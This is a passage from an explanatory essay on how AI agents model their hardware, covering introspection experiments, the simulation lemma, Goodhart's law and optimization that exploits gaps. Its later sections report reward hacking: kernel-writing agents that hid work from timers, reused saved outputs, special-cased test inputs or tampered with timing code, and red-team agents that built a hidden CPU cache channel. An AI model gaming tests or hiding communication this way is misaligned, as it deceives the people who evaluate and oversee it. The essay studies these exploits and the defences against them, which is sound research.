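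Some of these reports may be due to suggestion. Under injection, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the settings Lederman and Mahowald consider reliable, it reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. When it misidentified the thought, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time, so it seems to detect that something is unusual without identifying it, which would be enough for a hardware alarm.

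Results differ on whether models can detect meaningless disturbances. When Zou and colleagues replaced concepts with random vectors of the same size, their models did worse than chance at detecting them. Fornasiere and colleagues' models usually detected random noise, though rarely when it was weak. They may have done better because the noise affected every layer across a whole sentence, instead of one layer at one token.

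An outside detector can locate a disturbance in a model's activations more accurately than the model itself can. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple classifier to identify from a model's activations which of nine sentences had been disturbed. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. The finished model reached 89.6%, but only 37.7% when the disturbance entered at a different layer. The classifier beat chance even on an untrained network, so locating a disturbance doesn't require any general ability to examine one's own reasoning.

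Another of Lindsey's experiments forged part of a language model's history, much as histories are forged in Orseau and Ring's model. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the language model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say the word. It usually said the word was an accident. When the concept of bread was also injected into the activations from before that word, the language model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. It was apparently comparing the word with a trace of its earlier intention, so a forger who alters both can defeat the check. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites two studies in which researchers altered models' written reasoning and asked the models whether anyone had tampered with it. The models detected the tampering at modest rates.

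A hardware fault differs from these disturbances. An injected vector changes thousands of numbers together and leaves the rest of the model working, while a typical flipped bit changes one number. A harmless flip might give the model nothing to notice, and a flip that produces invalid numbers might leave it unable to report the fault. Both kinds were common in the experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues. A fault in the weights can affect every sentence, leaving no normal one for comparison, and may also damage the calculations that produce the report. Real faults also come without an explanation. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to detect the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

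Because faults are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. Suppose a fault disturbs one answer in a million. If the model reports 20% of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal answers, only about one report in 50,000 would be genuine. Observing 0 false alarms in 100 trials can't rule out a 1% rate. For half of the reports to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in five million, and none of these experiments had nearly enough undisturbed trials to measure a rate that low.

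## What an agent loses by planning with an abstract model of computers

An agent that can't detect most of its own faults may still plan well if those faults rarely change how its plans turn out. The simulation lemma, a theorem, limits how far an agent can misjudge a plan because its world model is slightly wrong. This makes precise the claim that an abstract model of computers is adequate except in marginal cases.

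### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002. At each step, the agent takes an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with certain probabilities. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by g^t, where the discount factor g is slightly less than 1. The value of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards, which is at most 1/(1 − g). With g = 0.9999, the maximum is 10,000, so the agent in effect looks about 10,000 steps ahead.

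Suppose the agent's model gets the rewards right but, at any step, assigns up to a share e of the probability to the wrong next states. The lemma says that the model misjudges the value of any policy by at most

ge / (1 − g)²

If e is 10^−12, the limit is 10^−4 out of a possible 10^4, or one part in 100 million. The formula contains 1/(1 − g) twice because an error can happen at any of about 10,000 steps and can reduce the total later reward by up to 10,000.

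Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this formula exaggerates when e is large, because it counts the same probability as misplaced many times over. They track how much probability the model and reality still agree on, which is at least (1 − e)^t after t steps. This gives a lower limit:

1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e))

No lower limit is possible. The proof uses two tiny worlds that could stand for an abstract machine and a real one. In one, a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, it breaks down with probability e at each step, after which it earns nothing.

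| Error per step, e | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10^−6 | 100 | 99 |
| 10^−4 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 9,901 |

All these figures are out of a maximum value of 10,000.

The average processor in a large fleet makes about one silent error in 140 years. If each step lasts a second, e is about 2 × 10^−10. Even if every error ruined everything that came after it, the agent would misjudge a policy's value by about 0.02 out of 10,000. On a defective processor that errs seven times a year, the figure would be about 22. But if each step lasts a day, 10,000 steps cover 27 years, and errors on an average processor could reduce the total value by up to a sixth. The loss depends on how many ruinous errors the agent should expect over the whole period it plans for.

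The possible loss doubles when the agent uses the model to choose a policy, because the agent may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. For e = 10^−12, the possible loss is still only 0.0002 out of 10,000, so the abstract model is adequate for plans like these.

### Where the guarantee ends

The lemma requires the error to be small for every action in every state. Suppose an agent can lower its processor's supply voltage to save power. It earns 0.9 per step at the normal voltage, after paying for electricity, and 1 at the lower voltage. But at the lower voltage, each step has a 1% chance of a fault that permanently ends the agent's work. If the agent plans with an abstract model that leaves out the fault, it values the lower voltage at 10,000 and the normal one at 9,000. It therefore chooses the lower voltage, whose true value is 99.

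With e = 0.01, the original lemma allows an error of 1,000,000, which is 100 times the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. Lobel and Parr's version allows an error of 9,901, which is exactly how much this agent overestimates the value of the lower voltage.

The guarantee still covers policies that never change the voltage, because a policy's value depends only on the states it reaches and the actions it takes. But the agent picks whatever scores best in its model, and an action often scores well because the model omits its drawbacks.

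*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for models learned from data. This version uses the average error on the data instead of the worst error, but adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. An agent that has watched its computer run normally for years has a very low average error, but the guarantee weakens as its plans depart from what it has seen. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that any improvement has to come from training the model differently, because the bound cannot be tightened. For hardware, this could mean learning most about the conditions that the agent's own plans might create.

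The agent also can't calculate e from the abstract model, because that model has no broken state. Someone has to supply e from fleet statistics or tests. The lemma also assumes that the agent carries out its policy. If a fault makes the processor choose a different action, that fault has to count toward e, as if the agent's command had failed to take effect.

### Average error and worst error

The simulation lemma uses the worst error over all states and actions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines several other ways to measure how good an abstract model is. It uses causal models, which predict what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable to a chosen value.

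To predict the high-level effect of an intervention on a detailed model, one can either compute the result in the detailed model and then translate it into high-level terms, or translate the intervention first and compute the result in the high-level model. If both methods always give the same answer, the abstraction is exact. Otherwise, the distance between their answers is the abstraction's error.

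In the strictest definition, the model's error is the largest such distance over all permitted interventions and circumstances. A milder definition averages over circumstances, and another uses the probability that the error exceeds some serious size. Beckers and colleagues also weight each way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability, noting that the purpose of an abstraction is often "to exclude rare low-level boundary cases". For example, someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do this.

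In an abstract machine, reading from memory changes nothing. Suppose one in 10^12 of the read sequences in ordinary programs flips a bit in a neighboring row. The abstract model's average error is then 10^−12, but it is always wrong about the sequences that cause flips. People who consider abstract models adequate tend to cite averages, such as the failure rates of large computer fleets, while people who expect blind spots tend to cite worst cases, such as Rowhammer. Both can be right about the same chip, but the average is a poor guide once an attacker picks the inputs or a search favors inputs the model gets wrong.

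An abstract model's error can also depend on the environment. According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), earlier work typically fixed the environment and took either the average or the worst error over interventions. The paper combines errors across environments as well. For a chip, these could be temperatures and supply voltages, and a test at room temperature is weak evidence of the error at 90°C.

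### When to consult the physical model

An agent that has both an abstract and a physical model of its computer can consult the physical model when the expected gain outweighs the time and computation required. The expected gain is the probability that the physical model would change the agent's plan, times the improvement from that change.

Suppose an agent is about to run a day-long calculation, and a wrong result would cost $200,000. Moving the job to a machine known to be sound costs $20. At the fleet average, the chance of a silent error that day is one in 50,000, so the expected loss is $4 and moving the job isn't worth the money.

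About one processor in a thousand is defective, and a defective one makes an error about one day in 50. If the agent's processor is defective, the expected loss is $4,000, and moving the job would save $3,980 on average. A perfect diagnostic test would be worth a thousandth of that, or $3.98. A realistic test that finds 40% of defective processors is worth $1.59, so the agent should run it if it costs $1. If a wrong result would cost only $20,000, the same test is worth 15 cents, and the agent should skip it.

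An agent that models the computer purely as an abstract machine would put the expected loss at zero and never run the test, whatever was at stake. To do better, it needs only the test's success rate, two other rates and some prices, not a simulation of the chip. These numbers give a threshold, so the agent doesn't need to repeat the calculation for every job. It should test before any job where a mistake would cost more than $126,000 and can ignore the hardware the rest of the time.

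### Ordinary plans that depend on hardware

Even without errors, many ordinary plans depend on facts that an abstract model of a computer leaves out. In the model, the computer has no temperature, uses no electricity and keeps every stored value until a program changes it.

An agent that wants to preserve an archive for 50 years can't rely on stored data staying intact. If a drive has a 2% chance of failing each year, a single copy has a 64% chance of being lost in that time. Two copies on separate drives that nobody checks have a 40% chance of both being lost. If the agent checks both drives every month and replaces any that has failed, it loses the archive only if both fail in the same month, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening in 50 years. These figures assume independent failures, so the drives shouldn't be in the same building.

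Heat and power limit how much work a computer can do at once. If a cooling system can remove 100 kilowatts, an agent can't run 150 accelerators at 700 watts each for long, although nothing in their instruction sets rules it out. Power management can also mislead an agent about how fast its code runs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes a timing program that paused between trials. The pauses let the GPU's clock slow down, which led the researchers to withdraw a correct claim of a speedup.

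### Agents that write code for particular chips

AI agents already deal with hardware most directly when they try to make code run faster. They write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. Two kernels can compute the same matrix product at very different speeds because one moves less data or makes better use of the chip's special circuits.

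In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured what an agent loses by ignoring a chip's specialized circuits. They gave coding agents kernels to speed up on Arm processors, with 40 tool calls for each kernel. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna produced kernels that ran at 1.07 times the speed of expert ones when it could use the chip's special instructions, and at 0.30 times the expert speed when it had to write ordinary code and leave the rest to the compiler.

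An agent can know that an instruction exists and still use it badly. On established instructions, the best agents' code ran up to 2.74 times as fast as a general-purpose library but reached only 0.70 times the speed of Arm's hand-tuned kernels. Arm's newer SME2 instructions work on whole tiles of a matrix and require a different style of program. With these instructions, speed relative to expert code fell by more than half for three of five models. In one matrix multiplication, Claude Opus 4.8 used the tiles and reached 94% of expert speed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the older style and reached 6%.

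In another test, giving GPT-5.6 Luna access to the new instructions slowed its kernels from 14% of expert speed to 9%. Arm's documentation raised their speed to 13%, mostly because the agent went back to the old instructions. Huang and colleagues also observed that agents rarely inspect the machine code their programs compile to, although human experts often do.

The best agent already beats the experts on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 26 tasks, with up to 350 turns per task. They scored speed relative to Claude Fable 5's first correct attempt, and the expert kernels scored 2.33.

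| Model | Working alone | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |

The advice covered the algorithm, the movement of data and the GPU's execution mechanisms, but included no code. GPT-6 Astra gained most from the advice about algorithms. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from advice about execution mechanisms than from advice about moving data. These results suggest that Astra needed less help with the hardware.

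Results from a few months earlier were weaker, partly because the agents got no feedback. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write each kernel in a single reply and kept the best of five replies. GPT-5.5's kernels were 0.88 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, when PyTorch could use the GPU's fast matrix circuits and the tests of correctness were stricter than usual. By the usual measure, which switches off PyTorch's use of those circuits, the figure was 1.43. Of the correct kernels, 28% used more memory than PyTorch, which can make a program fail when the GPU's memory is nearly full.

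A faster kernel speeds up a whole program only as much as the program uses it. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and becomes σ times as fast, the time saved is

s(1 − 1/σ)

Agarwal and colleagues found a median speedup of 1.235 among the GPT-5.6 kernels that beat standard kernels. A speedup of that size saves 7.6% of the total time if the operation takes up 40% of it, and 0.6% if it takes up 3%. They estimate realistic savings of 1.3% for a language model with 70 billion parameters and 8.6% for a recommendation system. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites a benchmark in which kernels that were several times faster made the whole program at most 1.25 times as fast.

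Larger savings are possible, because Agarwal and colleagues counted matrix multiplication as already optimal. In *KernelShift*, Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote 18 matrix-multiplication kernels for two language models on an Arm processor. The models processed prompts 1.3 to 1.57 times as fast and generated text 1.04 to 1.1 times as fast. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels without human help, and this and other kernel work cut the cost of running its models by 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol also supervised the training of a smaller model and intervened on its own when hardware failed. An agent with only an abstract model of computers could not rewrite kernels or supervise training well.

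### Checking without end

An agent that knows its hardware can fail may have the opposite problem and never stop checking its work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises this possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always do a little better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. It might therefore keep building equipment to count and check them without limit.

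Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It starts with a one-in-a-thousand doubt that they exist, and each check cuts that doubt to a tenth of its previous value. The first check raises its expected utility by 0.0009 and the tenth by 9 × 10^−13. The gains never reach zero, and stopping gains nothing, so the agent keeps checking. The certainty bound makes the problem worse. It means that further checks on the same computer eventually stop helping, which gives the agent a reason to build different computers.

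A utility penalty on the resources the agent uses can limit its checking. If each check reduces utility by 10^−9, the agent stops after six, because a seventh would gain only 9 × 10^−10. The penalty has to cover everything the agent might use, or the agent will do its checking with resources that carry no penalty. Capping the agent's utility doesn't help, since the utility in this example can't exceed 1 anyway.

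A goal can also include limits, for example to make ten paperclips by Friday with one kilogram of wire and an hour of computing. This works if the limits restrict what the agent may do, but if they are just more facts it has to make certain of, they give it more to check.

Another reply is to have the agent stop checking once it is confident enough. But if its designers assume perfect hardware, they might set the threshold at 1 − 10^−15. If the chance of a fault is 10^−12, the agent's confidence can't rise above about 1 − 10^−12, so it would never stop. A threshold of 99.9% avoids this, as does a fixed number of checks.

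Bostrom's argument is sound for an agent that maximizes the probability of success and gives no weight to the resources it uses. But an agent that believed its computer was perfect could still doubt its cameras and keep counting, so the argument doesn't show that modeling hardware is a mistake. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that must stop after a set amount of work, like those in the kernel experiments. Such limits can have little effect on performance. When Huang and colleagues raised the limit from 40 tool calls to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.6's kernels became 23% to 25% faster, but almost all of the gain came in the first 20 extra calls.

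## Whether strong optimization finds the gaps beneath an abstraction

An abstract model of a chip can hide opportunities as well as dangers. If the chip differs from its description, a program that uses this gap may do better than any program that would work on the abstract machine. Whether a search finds such a gap depends on where it tests programs, how many it tries, and how much using the gap improves performance.

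### Three kinds of search

Suppose an engineer wants the fastest program for a task on a particular chip, and the chip has an undocumented quirk that makes one odd sequence of instructions finish early.

A planner that searches only its own abstract model calculates each program's running time from the published time for each instruction. If an odd sequence of instructions runs faster on the real hardware than this calculation shows, the planner can't choose it for its speed, because the model doesn't include the difference.

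Such a planner can still be misled by effects that exist only in its model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems found solutions that surprised their developers. In one, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The controller learned movements that kept the imitation's monsters from ever shooting a fireball. The trick relied on an error in the network, so it would not work in the real game.

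A trial-and-error search runs each program on the real chip, times it and keeps the fastest. If it happens to try a sequence of instructions that runs fast because of a quirk in the chip, it can keep that sequence without representing the quirk, because the chip's physics affects every measurement.

A planner that knows the physics can deliberately look for quirks in the hardware, and researchers now build AI agents to do this. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) uses language models to help find information that leaks from hardware. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses several agents to work out a processor's undocumented internal design and look for vulnerabilities.

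Trial and error can produce an agent that exploits hardware it doesn't model. An agent with no concept of voltage may still behave in ways that take advantage of it if developers selected the agent, or the programs it writes, by how well they did on a physical machine. Developers select nearly all AI systems this way, because they train them on real chips and keep the versions that score best. Conversely, an agent that understands a gap perfectly may have no use for it.

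### Are there always gaps to find?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that almost all real-world domains are "rich", meaning that they have too many irregular possibilities for people to search through all the best strategies, and that their known rules don't let people easily prove an outcome impossible. Chess as a mathematical game has fixed rules, but a player in a real game can also bribe the opponent, switch the pieces when nobody is looking or sabotage the cameras. Yudkowsky's examples also include turning badly designed circuits into a radio to reach a nearby wireless network.

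Yudkowsky also states the claim as a probability, since "almost all" is vague. He says people should assign at least a one-in-three chance to a superintelligence having strategies they can't foresee, unless its options are about as simple as reporting whether a mathematical statement has a proof.

The argument relies on the fact that most things affect many other things. Yudkowsky offers a counterpoint in his own notes. A pebble thrown on Earth affects the Moon gravitationally, but this influence doesn't seem usefully controllable. No AI could pick a particular effect on the Moon and produce it by choosing how to throw the pebble.

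Many physical influences inside a computer are of no use to a program. When a signal on one wire disturbs the voltage on a neighboring wire, signal restoration usually removes the disturbance at the next gate, before it can change a result. Rowhammer works because repeated disturbances can push a memory cell past the point where it changes value. Timing is easier to control than stored values because signal restoration doesn't hide how long an operation takes. The rich-domain argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a machine has no gaps, but it doesn't show that any given machine has one worth using.

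### How many options it takes

A simple model shows how the number of options matters. A search draws options at random, scores them and keeps the best. The scores of ordinary options follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One option in a million uses a gap and scores 10.

If the share of options that use the gap is q, a search that tries n options finds the gap with probability

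1 − (1 − q)^n

The chance of finding the gap is about one in a thousand with a thousand options and 99.995% with ten million. A search that finds the gap practically always chooses it, because an ordinary option has less than a one in 10^23 chance of scoring above 10. Someone who had watched the search pick the best of a thousand options many times would be badly wrong about what it picks from ten million, even though it works the same way at both sizes.

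Now suppose the gap is worth only 4 points. An ordinary option beats it about once in 32,000 tries.

| Options tried | Typical best ordinary score | Winner uses a gap worth 10 | Winner uses a gap worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 3% | 1.1% |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 63% | almost never |
| 10 million | 5.3 | 99.995% | almost never |

The search is most likely to choose the smaller gap when it tries about 30,000 options. If it tries fewer, it probably won't find the gap, and if it tries many more, it finds ordinary options that are better. Stronger optimization therefore makes a search more likely to use a gap only if the gap is better than the best ordinary options.

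Drawbacks to using a gap have the same effect as a smaller payoff. If using the gap worth 10 takes extra power or risks a crash, and this subtracts 6 points, the gap is worth 4 and the last column applies.

A gap is also much harder to find when getting partway to it earns no reward. Suppose a gap needs three ingredients, each present in one option in a million, and the score rises only when all three are there. Only one option in 10^18 has them all, so a search of ten million options has about a one in a hundred billion chance of finding the gap. But if each ingredient raises the score by itself, a search that builds on its best option so far can collect them one at a time, in about three million tries.

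A search can also improve by exploring better, without trying more options. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the dungeon game NetHack whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a mold that caused hallucinations, which made a nearby monster look like the Oracle to the program that checked for success. The program recorded a success in 40% of games, on a task at which earlier methods often failed. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply and reached rarer parts of the game.

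### How much of the winning score is real

In the selection model, a high score may or may not mean that the program is good. The quirk in the chip really does make the program faster, while the NetHack agent's success was false. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Mathematical versions of the law write

M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score, G is the true value and ξ is the error.

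When a search picks options with very high M, the result depends mainly on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. Suppose G and ξ are independent and follow the same bell curve. The best of ten million options then has a measured score of about 7.5, about half of which is true value. More searching still raises the true value, but only half as fast as the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that in this case the correlation between M and G among the top options weakens, but very slowly.

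El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a worse result when the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but not extremely rare, and has a thicker tail than the true value. Among the top options, a higher score then tends to mean a lower true value. They suggest that selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between M and G over all options. With a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995, and picking the best of ten million options is far more selective than keeping the top 1%.

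*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average true value of options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error in the score has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average falls back to that of options chosen at random.

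Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If the true value and the error both follow bell curves, selection still raises the true value as long as it varies more than the error. But in an example where large errors tend to occur in options with low true value, selection drives the true value down to its minimum. Among heavy-tailed errors, those with lighter tails make this happen faster. So one can't predict the harm from the weight of the tail without also knowing which options have the errors.

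If a gap is worth at most 10 points, a search would have to try about 10^23 options before ordinary ones began to reach 10. In any realistic search, nearly all the top scores therefore come from the gap, as they would with a heavy-tailed error, although the gap doesn't strictly have a heavy tail because its effect is limited.

Hardware faults can make a score wrong even if none of the options uses a gap. If a fault produces a value as far off as some of those on Ma and colleagues' servers, the search can choose a mediocre option. Suppose a search spends a minute scoring each of ten million options, which takes 19 processor-years. At the average rate for large fleets, the chance of at least one silent error is about 13%, although only some errors would raise a score. On defective processors that each err seven times a year, there would be about 130 errors.

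Scoring the winner again on a different machine catches nearly all such errors, but it misses any gap that the winner uses reliably on every chip of the same design.

To find out which kind of tail occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues took models that score language models' answers during training and had them score thousands of random or generated texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. Scores for programs that agents write and test on real hardware seem to have a heavier tail, because most programs gain little speed while a few appear to run hundreds of times as fast.

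### Linear networks that were not linear

Each layer of a neural network normally ends with a nonlinear step. Without these steps, the layers only multiply and add, so any number of them are mathematically equivalent to one. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows that this is not exactly true on a computer, and compares a method that ignores this gap between the mathematics and the machine with one that can use it.

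The network stored its numbers in a 32-bit format whose smallest ordinary positive value, m, is 2^−126. In the software OpenAI used, most operations turned any smaller number into zero. Adding 0.4m and 0.5m and then dividing by m gives 0, because both numbers become zero before the division, but dividing each by m first and then adding gives 0.9. Arithmetic this close to zero is therefore nonlinear, so it can replace the missing steps.

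The usual training method, backpropagation, calculates how each weight affects the network's error using formulas that treat the arithmetic as exact and so leave out the rounding. Evolution strategies, the alternative, change the weights slightly at random, run the network, and move the weights toward the changes that worked best. Both methods trained a linear network to recognize handwritten digits.

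| Training method | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies | over 99% | 96.7% |

The evolution strategies cut the errors on new images by more than half, even though no part of the method represented how computers round numbers. A search can therefore exploit a gap without representing it, if it runs its candidates on the system that has the gap.

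The researchers already knew about the rounding and scaled the network's numbers down to the range where it matters, so the experiment doesn't show that a search would have found the gap by itself. The chip and its software followed their rules exactly, so the gap wasn't a hardware fault, and an agent that modeled those rules could predict every result without any physics. The mistake was to treat the computer's numbers as the real numbers of mathematics.

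Searches have also exploited physics directly. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 case in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

### Accelerator code that gamed its tests

The best recent evidence comes from AI agents that write GPU kernels. Tests check whether each kernel's output is correct and measure how long it takes to run, and agents often try many versions. Since 2025, several groups have found that some of the fastest kernels were fast because of flaws in the tests.

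Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, built a system at Sakana AI in which language models write kernels and improve the best ones over many rounds. On 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems, the average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after they removed the flawed tasks. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Earlier that year, the company had acknowledged a similar problem with its published results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

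Other groups found different flaws in the same tests. According to *Kevin* (2025), a kernel could pass after computing only part of its output, because the memory it was given could still hold the correct answer from an earlier run. The model in *CUDA-L1* (2025) learned during training to do some of its work where the timer didn't count it, and to save results for later tests.

Strong optimization can exploit a poor choice of test data. One KernelBench task is to compute a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, but the benchmark's standard test uses no negative inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. It passed with a speedup of 374 times. They then tested kernels on hidden inputs, including negative, larger and much smaller numbers, and found that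 shortcuts tied to the test data affected 11.6% of the problems.

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran agents on 235 kernel problems and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for gaming the tests. Some kernels hid work from the timer or reused outputs saved from an earlier run. Others altered the timing functions or calculated with less precision than the task required.

These agents combine trial and error with knowledge of the system they are exploiting. A language model is trained on a lot of text about GPU programming and how people measure speed, which informs the options it tries. In the selection model, this knowledge raises q, the share of options that use a gap. If q rises from one in a million to one in ten, ten tries will find the gap about 65% of the time.

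In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for ways to pass a kernel test without doing the task. Two agents that could read the test's source code thought of slowing down the program used for comparison, and one of them reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Agents without the source code did not find this method in any of 49 attempts. The numbers are small, and a method that agents find in 5% of blind attempts could still have been missed in all 49, but the result fits the idea that knowledge makes an obscure gap easier to find.

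### Why the known exploits are mostly in software

The exploits in the kernel experiments used flaws in the tests and the surrounding software, and none involved a physical fault. Similarly, of the six cases in Dharna and colleagues' collection in which a system exploited its environment, four involved simulators or game software, one involved a person, and only one used a physical effect.

Some engineers argue that physical attacks are rarely worth the effort. They say that eight years after Rowhammer was discovered, dozens of research teams had reproduced it but nobody had found criminals using it. The attack works only in special conditions, and the target usually has to be running the attacker's code already. An intelligent attacker faces the same physical limits as anyone else and would normally choose an easier method.

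The technical part of this argument has become weaker. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that overcame the error correction on a workstation GPU and gave the attacker full control of the host computer. This demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not that it is worth the effort. Finding a new hardware flaw also takes unusual skills. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* (August 2026) argues that hardware vulnerabilities still require specialists, even though AI is speeding up security testing. If agents like those in *ProcReverser* work well, finding these flaws will take less effort and expertise.

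Another explanation is that searches find the more common gaps first. Suppose one option in ten thousand uses a software gap, one in a billion uses a hardware gap, and both score 10. A search of a million options finds about a hundred that use the software gap and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one that uses the hardware gap. If it picks at random among the options tied for first place, it picks the hardware gap about once in 100,000 searches. A thousand such searches would almost certainly select only software exploits. The record of known exploits is therefore weak evidence that hardware gaps are absent or useless.

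Test design also affects the record. Lin and colleagues fixed the GPU's clock at 1,500 MHz and cleared one of its caches before every timed run. They did this to make the measurements reliable, but it also removed two physical effects that a kernel might have used to seem faster. Reviewers can recognize a program that alters the timer by reading its code, but they might mistake a program that gained from a quirk of the chip for an unusually good one.

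A simple physical model of the chip helps to expose cheating of either kind. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task:

minimum time = max(operations / peak speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Lin and colleagues' GPU can move 8 terabytes a second to or from its memory, so a kernel that has to move 8 gigabytes takes at least a millisecond. If the test measures half a millisecond, the kernel has skipped some of the work or interfered with the timer, or the calculated minimum is wrong. They treat such results as a reason to investigate. The test doesn't need a list of known tricks, but it misses any kernel that cheats and still has a measured time above the minimum.

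If easier-to-find gaps explain the record, then once they are closed, most searches at the same level of effort should find no gap and return legitimate solutions. In the example above, after someone fixed the software, one in a thousand searches of a million options would use the hardware gap. Much stronger searches should begin to find the hardware gap regularly, and a search of ten billion options would almost always find it.

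Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when designers close software gaps one after another. They first showed that leading models, when told to cheat, could pass 323 of 1,968 computer tasks (16%) without really doing them. Many tasks had several unrelated flaws. In one task, the agents found three different ways to fake setting up a virtual display.

The researchers then had one AI agent look for exploits and another repair the test after each success, which forced the first agent to look for a different flaw. In the full version, a third agent confirmed that legitimate solutions still passed. On KernelBench, this process cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% and that of a stronger attacker without hints from 76% to 0%. It worked less well on Terminal Bench, which has more varied tasks. There, the success rate of known exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and that of the stronger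 attacker without hints fell from 39% to 17%.

The KernelBench result supports the first prediction. After the repairs closed the software gaps, the attackers failed rather than turning to physical exploits. But they made far fewer attempts than a large search would, and their instructions and training probably directed them toward software, so the result is weak evidence about much stronger searches.

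In one reported case, agents communicated through the hardware when easier routes were closed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that test agents with no network or shared files sent information through a timing effect in the processor.

The presence of easier gaps is probably a better explanation for the absence of timing exploits than for the absence of exploits that flip bits. Timing effects are common and repeatable, and using them slightly better usually brings a small reward, so a search can learn to exploit them step by step. Most bit flips do nothing or crash the program, and a flip helps only if it hits the right bit, so a search gets little reward for partial progress. As designers fix the software around their tests, the next exploits should therefore involve shared caches, clock speeds and heat. Exploits that corrupt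 stored data should come later, mostly from planners that know the physics and deliberately look for them.

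## Whether an agent is safer if it knows nothing of its hardware

Planners that understand the physics of their machines are the most likely to corrupt stored data on purpose, so designers might prefer, for safety, an agent that lacks this understanding. An agent that doesn't know it runs on a computer can't plan to alter that computer, copy itself to another one or stop people from switching it off.

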